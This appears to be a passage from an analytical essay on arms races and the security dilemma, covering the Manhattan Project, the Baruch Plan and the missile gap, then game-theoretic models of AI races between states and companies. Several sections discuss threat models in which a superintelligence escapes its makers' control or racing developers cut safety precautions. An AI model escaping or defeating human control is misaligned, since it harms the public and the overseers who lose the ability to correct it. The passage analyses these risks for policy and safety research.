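In his 1978 article, Jervis singled out two things that decide how bad the dilemma is. One is whether attacking is easier than defending. If a dollar spent on defence cancels more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the race peters out. The other is whether a state can buy weapons that protect it without threatening anybody, as a line of forts does. Together they give four situations, with Jervis's examples:

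| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive weapons look like offensive ones | Doubly dangerous (Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it) | A milder dilemma (most periods of history) |
| Defensive weapons look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible (missile submarines that the enemy can easily find) | Doubly stable (Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons) |

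Leaders' beliefs about a weapon can matter as much as what the weapon does. Before 1914, Europe's leaders misread their own military technology. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that the attacker wins, so in the summer of 1914 they hurried to strike first. Their armies then ran into trenches and machine guns, which favored the defender.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of "defensive". Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on being able to retaliate. A missile shield became threatening because a country that had one might strike first and survive the retaliation. Jervis thought land-based missiles were a problem because they could destroy the other side's missiles as well as its cities. He much preferred submarine missiles because they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for finding the other side's submarines.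 One country could therefore build as many as it liked without the other having to respond. This works only while submarines stay hard to find and both governments think that being able to retaliate is enough.

Jervis's two tests also apply to engineered pathogens, which he did not discuss. Attack looks easier than defence, since releasing a virus takes much less time than developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population. Attack and defence are also hard to tell apart, because scientists who want to make a vaccine usually have to grow the microbe and study how it infects people. Even a finished vaccine could alarm neighbouring countries, as a missile shield does, because a country that had quietly vaccinated its own people could release the disease more safely. However, a contagious germ is a poor way to seize territory and may spread back to the country that released it.

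AI is harder to classify. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner patch them or break into someone else's computers, and a data centre looks the same from above whether the people using it are designing drugs or weapons. So AI does badly on the second test. Its result on the first depends on how much advantage a lead gives. If a head start of a few months would let one country disable another's defences, the situation is doubly dangerous, but if the country behind would have time to catch up before it suffered serious harm, it can safely wait. Nobody knows which is true, and governments may well act on the wrong belief, as they did in 1914.

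Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, denies that the balance between offence and defence matters this much. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, choosing less threatening weapons will do little good. But a constant pressure to compete can't by itself explain why the superpowers kept competing in missiles but agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, which is roughly what Jervis's reasoning would recommend.

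### The German bomb

German chemists split uranium in Berlin in December 1938, and the physicists who had fled Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were. Many people thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Yet President Roosevelt's first committee on uranium had very little staff or money and did virtually nothing for two years, the historian James Hershberg says in *James Hershberg's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project). Fear of a German bomb became urgent when researchers in Britain, which was under German bombardment, concluded that a bomb was feasible and that Germany might already be building one.

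The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, soon took resources from other work. In August 1943, the committee overseeing it thought Germany might get a usable bomb first if the war was long. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, quotes the committee's warning that the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could strike back.

The Germans were barely competing. By the end of 1942, they had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* explains that Nazi officials and German scientists did not think a bomb could be ready in time for a war they expected to win quickly. They also seem to have known almost nothing about the American effort. After the war, the British secretly recorded captured German physicists trying to remember any sign of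 it. In the transcripts quoted in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the physicists recall a few scraps from 1940 and a later rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, Wellerstein (2016) includes among several reasons why Germany built no bomb that the Germans lacked "the fear of an Allied project that the Allies had of them".

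In November 1944, an American intelligence unit called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Strasbourg, where its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that German physicists had left behind. He correctly concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one before the war ended. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how readily the American leadership accepted this. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, told Eisenhower's chief of staff that the general could take "a couple more years" to win if necessary. In December, an American agent called Moe Berg attended a lecture by the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich, carrying a pistol and orders to kill him if a German bomb seemed close, but decided there was no need.

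The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany ceased to be a nuclear threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason in December 1944, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August.

Makhijani attributes this largely to momentum. The project had used so much money and material that its managers needed results to justify it. James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". A War Department official joked that if the project succeeded, Congress wouldn't investigate it, and if it failed, Congress wouldn't investigate anything else. Rotblat thought that many of his colleagues simply wanted to find out whether the bomb would work.

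Momentum is only part of the explanation, because the United States was still at war with Japan. As early as May 1943, the project's senior committee thought the best first target was the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. One reason was that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn much from a bomb that failed to go off. So the people in charge had another use for the weapon long before they lost their original reason for building it. They also had the Soviet Union to fear. Houghton shows that the government enlarged Alsos after Strasbourg instead of disbanding it, and used it to keep German uranium and physicists out of Soviet hands.

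The decision to start the atomic bomb project seems hard to fault given what anyone knew in 1941. Truthout's opinion piece *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* argues that it looks wrong only with hindsight. The decision to continue is more troubling. Fear of Germany had prompted the project, but when that fear turned out to be groundless, almost nobody in charge saw this as a reason to reconsider.

### The Baruch Plan

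After World War II, the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, oversaw a report on how to do it, which the government published in March 1946. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of its ideas.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone would fail. If every country ran its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to guess what each one was for, since the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The report proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. This would make preparations for attack easier to recognize, and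 three decades later Jervis explained why that matters. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that a country that seized the ones on its soil would not gain a monopoly.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones before setting up a system of control. He refused to give up the veto, and his government objected to the kind of inspection the Americans wanted. In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained,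 and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

Both governments had some idea of the other's nuclear capability when they negotiated. The Americans had only a handful of bombs, but General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build one. Waiting therefore seemed safe. Stalin had detailed information from spies inside the project and had ordered an all-out Soviet programme in August 1945.

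Historians disagree about whether a deal was possible. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither side would take the risks an agreement required, and that the American terms would have preserved the American monopoly while the Soviet Union opened itself to inspection. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), is more critical of Baruch and thinks his terms amounted to an ultimatum. Acheson came to think that Moscow would see the sanctions as a threat of war. David Holloway, who drew on Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a friendlier approach would have changed much, because Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb.

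Holloway's argument seems stronger, mainly because of the dates. Stalin's crash programme was ten months old when Baruch spoke, and softer wording seems unlikely to have made Stalin stop it. He also had reasons to keep inspectors out that had little to do with American bombs, such as his prison camps and the weak Soviet economy.

But this doesn't rule out fear of a rival. Holloway thinks Stalin did not expect war soon but did expect the Americans to use their atomic monopoly to bully him. Jervis's 2001 article describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for safety but no arrangement within their reach would make both feel safe. Friendlier diplomacy doesn't help much in that case. Baruch's critics have a stronger point about who should disarm first, since each side was asking the other to be defenceless for a while. *Agreements that change rivals' incentives* discusses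 verification, which might have shortened that period.

The aim of arms control soon had to change. In 1952, Truman appointed a panel under Oppenheimer to suggest a new approach. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) recounts that the panel warned that the United States and the Soviet Union might soon be able to strike each other "direct and crippling blows", and wanted arms regulation to eliminate this capability.

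### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American analysts had little information about how many such missiles the Soviet Union was making, so they estimated how many it could make. In 1958, they thought it might have 500 within about three years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Senator John F. Kennedy attacked President Eisenhower over the "missile gap" and then made it an issue in his own presidential campaign.

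Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the missile gap. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found little sign of a large missile force, but they had covered only part of the country, and he did not want to reveal the flights. Satellite pictures began to arrive in August 1960. By September 1961, the official estimate of Soviet launchers was down to between 10 and 25, and the real number was probably about four, fewer than the United States had.

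The Kennedy administration went on building anyway, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

Fear of a Soviet missile lead was probably sincere in 1957, when Sputnik was new and the evidence was thin. It explains less of the American build-up in 1961. If fear had been the only cause, satellite pictures showing no such lead should have done more to stop the build-up. Air Force intelligence had produced some of the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Air Force stood to get the new missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, thought the Soviet force was much smaller. Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness, and 1,000 missiles was a compromise with generals who wanted several times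 as many. Jervis agrees that domestic politics made the misjudgement of the Soviet programme worse.

### Do leaders race against nobody?

People often conclude from the German bomb and the missile gap that leaders race against rivals who are behind or not racing at all. This conclusion deserves some suspicion because it appeals to anyone who wants to slow a technology down. Other judgements from the same period are evidence against it.

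| Who was judging whom | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The United States on Germany, 1943 | Perhaps a bomb before America had one | No bomb, and no serious attempt to build one |
| Germany on the Allies, 1942 | No bomb in time for the war | Two bombs used in August 1945 |
| The United States on the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No bomb before 1953 | First test in August 1949 |
| The United States on Soviet missiles, 1958 | Perhaps 500 within about three years | About four in 1961 |

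Two of these were overestimates and two were underestimates. Houghton shows that the Americans badly misjudged the Soviet bomb. They had done well against Germany, but then dismantled much of their atomic intelligence and fell back on guesswork. Western governments later failed to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which is covered in *Aggression: the pursuit of dominance*. The hydrogen bomb is a mixed case. The United States tested a full-scale device in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union tested a comparable one, so the opponents were right about the margin. But Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or weakness.

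So the record supports only the weaker lesson that governments know very little about their rivals' secret programmes, and sometimes overestimate them and sometimes underestimate them. A few famous cases can't show which error is more common. People are also more likely to remember the times a government raced a rival that wasn't competing, because those make good cautionary tales.

A country can be right, given what it knows, to build a weapon out of fear of a rival, even if the rival turns out not to be building one. Suppose that building the weapon means a loss of 1, that facing a rival's weapon without one means a loss of 10, and that there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is building. The expected loss is 2 from holding back and 1 from building, so the country builds. In four out of five such cases, the rival will turn out not to have been building.

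This calculation leaves out the risk of a catastrophic accident. Suppose building also carries a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost the country 20. The expected cost of building is then 3, so the country should hold back. The calculation also leaves out the effect on the rival, which may start building when it learns that the country has. *When restraint is in a rival's own interest* covers formal models of such races.

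### American officials on China and AI

Officials in Washington now reason about AI in much the same way. On 11 June 2026, Senator Tim Scott told a congressional hearing that the United States must not let China or any other adversary gain an edge in AI. Senator Jim Banks said that the leading nation would set the terms of the world economy and "command the high ground in military power". Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, reports that members of both parties wanted to keep the American lead. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the superhero of the contest and China as the supervillain, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*.

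Unlike Germany during the Manhattan Project, China is a real rival. It has capable AI companies, and the officials worry that it is eroding an American lead. *Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay about a history of the hydrogen bomb, argues that the race with the Soviet Union is a better guide to AI than the Manhattan Project. In both races, two real rivals each expect the technology to give the other the upper hand, and secrets leak from the leading laboratories.

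Bessent's remark is the most revealing because he ranks the danger of coming second above any danger from the technology itself, much as the military leaders do in the hypothetical case of autonomous weapons. The 2026 dispute over pacing AI, which means slowing the development of its capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is partly about which of these dangers is greater.

Mast's superhero illustrates how a security dilemma gets worse. Someone who thinks of his own country as the hero will find it hard to imagine that its strength frightens anyone. He and Banks were speaking at an event on export controls, which are meant to keep advanced technology away from China. Washington may see the controls as a precaution, but a Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to keep China weak and conclude that China needs its own chips and models even sooner.

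Fear of rivals can also lead to regulation, such as export controls. It makes governments more willing to adopt rules that slow the rival and less willing to adopt rules that slow their own companies. It is hard to know how much of the fear is real, because politicians have reason to cite China when they want to please an AI company or sound tough.

Companies fear rivals too. Gregory, in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that Elon Musk told American governors in 2017 that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and asked them to regulate it. Less than a week earlier, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, which Musk was then funding, had emailed him to say that the world was not prepared for what was coming and to set out a plan to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

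### When fear leads to restraint

Fear can also slow a race down. In October 1962, the United States discovered that Khrushchev was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy later put the odds of the crisis ending in war at between one in three and even. Within a year, the two governments had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed the partial test ban of 1963, which *Technologies that were restrained* covers. The crisis had made both leaders more afraid of nuclear war, and this fear, unlike fear of a rival, gave them a reason to cooperate.

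The Cuban missile crisis did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from fearing each other. Historians still argue about whether Khrushchev sent the missiles to protect Cuba and his own country or to put pressure on the West over Berlin. Jervis notes that fear may explain even the pressure over Berlin, since one of Khrushchev's aims there was to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. After Khrushchev had to withdraw the missiles, a senior Soviet diplomat told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles. The crisis had led both governments to give up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they could do without, but it had also convinced the Soviet government that it needed a far larger arsenal.

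## When restraint is in a rival's own interest

Premise 4 assumes that the reasons to race usually outweigh the reasons to hold back. Whether they do depends on how much a state would gain by winning, how much it would lose by coming second, and how likely and how bad a disaster would be.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to race to build a dangerous technology or to pause. A state that races alone gains W. A state that pauses while its rival races falls behind and loses L. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each state that races also adds a probability p of a disaster in which both lose C.

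If the rival pauses, racing brings a gain of W and an expected loss of p times C, so it pays when W is more than pC. If the rival races, racing saves a state from losing L but again adds an expected loss of pC, so it pays when L is more than pC. With W at 10, L at 20 and p at 0.1, the payoffs are:

| Expected payoff to one state | C = 50 | C = 150 | C = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
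| It races, the rival pauses | 5 | −5 | −20 |
| Both race | −10 | −30 | −60 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −25 | −35 | −50 |

When C is 50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up with −10 instead of 0. When C is 150, it is an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. When C is 300, pausing is better even if the rival races. The game changes at C = 100 and again at C = 200.

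W and L are the same in all three columns, so the rivalry is equally fierce in each. Showing that two states are bitter rivals with a lot to gain is therefore not enough to show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because that also depends on pC.

When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton reasoned like a state in the last column. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The project went ahead after its scientists calculated that the probability of ignition was tiny.

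It also matters whether W or L is larger. If W were 20 and L were 10, a C of 150 would produce a game of chicken, in which each state wants to race only if the other doesn't.

Some AI executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) take these answers to mean that each company would slow down if its rivals did. Neither man had to act on what he said, but Hassabis's answer does suggest this. Amodei's fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because players in that game also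 prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the first formal model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

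Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose the enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The model then has an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team would change by itself, in which the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning by about the same amount however many rivals it has, but the extra risk matters only if that team wins, which is less likely with more rivals.

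If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The leader now knows how close the runner-up is and has to cut its precautions enough to stay ahead. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 can keep a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it and still have some chance of success. Two closely matched teams therefore take almost no precautions.

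Less enmity between teams reduces the risk. Halving it to 0.5 eliminates the risk when two teams know nothing about capabilities, and cuts it from 67 to 42 percent when they know everything about them. Adding teams can also reduce the risk, but only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

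Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than defeat by a hated rival. This assumption rules out the second and third columns of the two-state example, so their results explain why racers cut corners but are little help in deciding whether racing is rational.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people do. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI is more likely to end in doom if someone builds it. Above a certain market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

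### Superintelligence and trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence should be afraid of racing, given what they already believe. These people think that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states care above all about their own survival.

An American project to build superintelligence could lead to war. If China and Russia expected the system to cancel out their nuclear weapons, they would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and they would have little time to develop controls because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people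 in charge of it would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, which might end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. An agreement would therefore still make sense even if inspectors could miss many violations.

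But these payoffs are only illustrative, and the confidence a state needs depends heavily on them. In the two-state example, a state needs to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival when C is 150, and more than 90 percent sure when C is 110.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational, like the one about military leaders and autonomous weapons. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If an agreement cut the 20 percent to 5, the United States would hold back, even with the same values and technology.

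Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who expect a sudden, decisive leap. Someone who expects a large but temporary advantage, with little risk of losing control, can want to race without contradicting themselves. So can someone who expects the leap but is confident of controlling the result, since Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

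*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely doom must be to turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If winning is worth W and doom is a loss of D, building alone has a negative expected value once the probability of doom exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

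This formula doesn't include L, the harm a state suffers if its rival wins, so however terrible it would be for China to win, that alone can't turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a larger L does mean that a state needs more confidence in its rival's restraint before showing restraint itself. In the two-state example with C at 150, raising L from 20 to 40 raises the confidence needed from 50 to 83 percent.

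In the essay's model, a state whose rival is racing should always race too, unless doom is certain. Only the first superintelligence matters, and if the rival is going to build one anyway, joining in adds no danger. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly assume that the expected cost of catastrophe is the same whether one or both of two countries accelerate AGI development instead of proceeding carefully. They find a prisoner's dilemma only if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds that cost. Otherwise the countries face an assurance game, though joint acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases.

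In the two-state example, pausing can be the best choice whatever the rival does only because a second racer adds to the danger. That assumption is plausible if accidents happen during development, or if a badly designed system could still do terrible harm even if another was built first. It is less plausible if the first superintelligence can stop all later ones. In that case, pausing alone is irrational unless disaster is certain, and restraint depends on whether the two sides can trust each other.

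Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that keep developing AI round after round until AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating alone is worth 6 units more than developing carefully if AGI arrives in this round. If the chance of that is 10 percent, cooperation holds as long as careful development is worth at least 0.67 units more in each round without AGI, perhaps because its products are more reliable. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development must be worth at least 6 units more in those rounds. So countries find it harder to cooperate when they think AGI is close, because they have less time to benefit from developing carefully.

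Other models also reach different conclusions. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan explains why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AGI, while admitting that it could end in catastrophe, by treating AGI as a contest to move first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative risks to the model can create the conditions for cooperation.

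### Four outcomes for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each race or pause. Four quantities decide what they do:

- the gap between their capabilities
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser gets just as much) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
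- the cost of losing control, C, where a safe win is worth 1
- the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes a lead less reliable

A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses takes no risk.

There are four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", either a joint pause or a joint race is stable. In "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

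Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give Preemption if C is below about 1.6, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is less attractive when states are less sure what it takes to win.

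Subversion happens only when the frontrunner has a large lead. If the frontrunner would win 95 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, it pauses however small C is, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard can raise its chance from 5 to 19 percent by racing, and it races unless C is above about 3.9. A big American lead might therefore make the United States more careful and China more reckless.

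The 15 percent is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. These figures are about advanced AI in general, whereas the 15 percent in the model is the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. In the model, the same number also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so lowering it reduces both the danger of a race and the head start. If it is 5 percent instead of 15, the cutoffs for evenly matched states become 2.9 and 5.2.

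Even when both states "pause" here, one of them still builds superintelligence, slowly and with no risk, and collects the prize. Nobody would collect it under a ban that stopped everyone, so the result supports careful development more than it supports a real moratorium.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The group's evidence for growing public concern is good, but it is harder to show that this concern outweighs officials' fear of a rival country, given remarks like Bessent's about China.

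### Choosing a speed

Most of these models allow each side only one choice, but real developers can speed up, slow down and react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. A company's capability is its total progress so far. Safety research moves a safety threshold forward at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

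There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time. This rate stays the same or rises as the company gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, by moving along the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they run no risk. Joint pacing is therefore better for both if the hazard is higher than the extra growth from racing, (1 − g)(α − β).

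With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. If the companies discount future profits at 25 percent a year, joint pacing is worth 5 times their current annual profit. Joint racing is worth about 5.9 times that profit if the hazard is 0.02, but only 4.3 times if it is 0.08. If the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the rising hazard does.

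This comparison shows which outcome the companies would choose if they could decide together. What they do separately depends on the equilibria, and for those the values of α and β matter as well as the difference between them. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the results are:

| Effective hazard | Better for both companies | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
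| Between 0.05 and 0.10 | Pacing | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.10 | Pacing | Pacing, but not always racing |

Joint pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same level of hazard at which it becomes better for both companies than joint racing. A company that races alone stays in front, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. It will therefore break away from joint pacing if joint racing would be better for it.

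But always racing remains an equilibrium beyond that point, until the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 0.10 here. At a hazard of 0.08, both companies would rather pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race forever. Above the upper cutoff, a company with a lead would do better to slow to the safe pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

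The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it depends on how much each company suffers from the other's progress. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.2, the lower cutoff would still be 0.05 but the upper one would be 0.15. Fiercer competition of this kind makes the two companies more likely to get stuck in a race that neither wants, even though pacing is no less attractive to them together.

Faster safety research helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the table fall to 0.02 and 0.04, because racing is then only slightly faster than the safe pace. But if the hazard rises steadily from zero, companies can still get stuck in a race, no matter how close g gets to 1.

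In the pacing equilibrium, a company with a lead slows down to let its rival catch up, and then they advance together. But if the leader is already too far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would cost too much profit and leave it in danger the whole time. Companies that put off pacing may therefore find that it is no longer in their interest.

The most worrying case is the top row of the table, where the hazard is constant at 0.04. Both companies prefer to race, although racing gives a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

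### Hidden progress and suspicion

Companies often have unreleased models in their laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag before a rival can see a new model. A company that secretly abandons pacing can race for the length of the lag before its rival responds, which gives it a lasting lead. With g at 0.5, a one-year lag gives it a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the two, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.08, the companies can tolerate a lag of about four years, compared with about 13 months at 0.06 and about six months at 0.055. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

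This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company can see its rival slow down and slow down in response. Finding out quickly whether a rival has slowed down therefore usually helps, even though knowing how capable it is can do harm.

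*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, shows why this is usually but not always true. In it, a company that stops can't start again, and each suspects that the other might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If a company thinks its rival is very unlikely to be rational, it races until disaster strikes. If each is moderately confident that the other is rational, the companies can either stop at once or race to ruin, and each outcome is an equilibrium. If that confidence is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

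Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow, but it also means that a side loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, though even faster detection can restore it.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume both sides agree about the danger. In the two-state example with C at 150, suppose one state puts p at 10 percent and the other at 5. The first is willing to pause if its rival does. The second thinks its expected loss from racing is only 7.5, less than the 10 it would gain, so it races whatever its rival does. The first state then races too. For the careful state, a rival that honestly disagrees about the risk is as bad as a "crazy" one. This gives governments a selfish reason to share evidence of danger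 with their rivals.

Most of these models also have only two players. In the same example, a state pauses only if it is more than 50 percent sure that nobody else will race. If it has seven rivals and each is independently 90 percent likely to pause, the chance that all of them will is 48 percent, so it races. The high cost of chips and data centres keeps the number of serious competitors small for now, but cheaper methods would allow more.

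Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government is competing with the other party at home while it competes with China. A pause that served the country could still make a president lose the next election, in which case the president's payoffs differ from those in the table.

The people who decide may not suffer the full harm of a disaster either. A leader who felt only a third of a loss of 150 would act as if C were 50, and would race no matter what the rival did. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that a leader's private gains can also be huge. An aging leader, for example, might live more or less forever if superintelligence were built quickly enough. The essay's author replied that few government officials think this way, but that the heads of AI companies very well might.

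## Greed: private gain, lobbying and captured regulators

The owners of a company that builds a dangerous technology keep most of the profit, while a disaster would hurt everyone. So they have a reason to resist strict rules even if they have no competitors, and they often have the money to do it.

### Concentrated gains and spread costs

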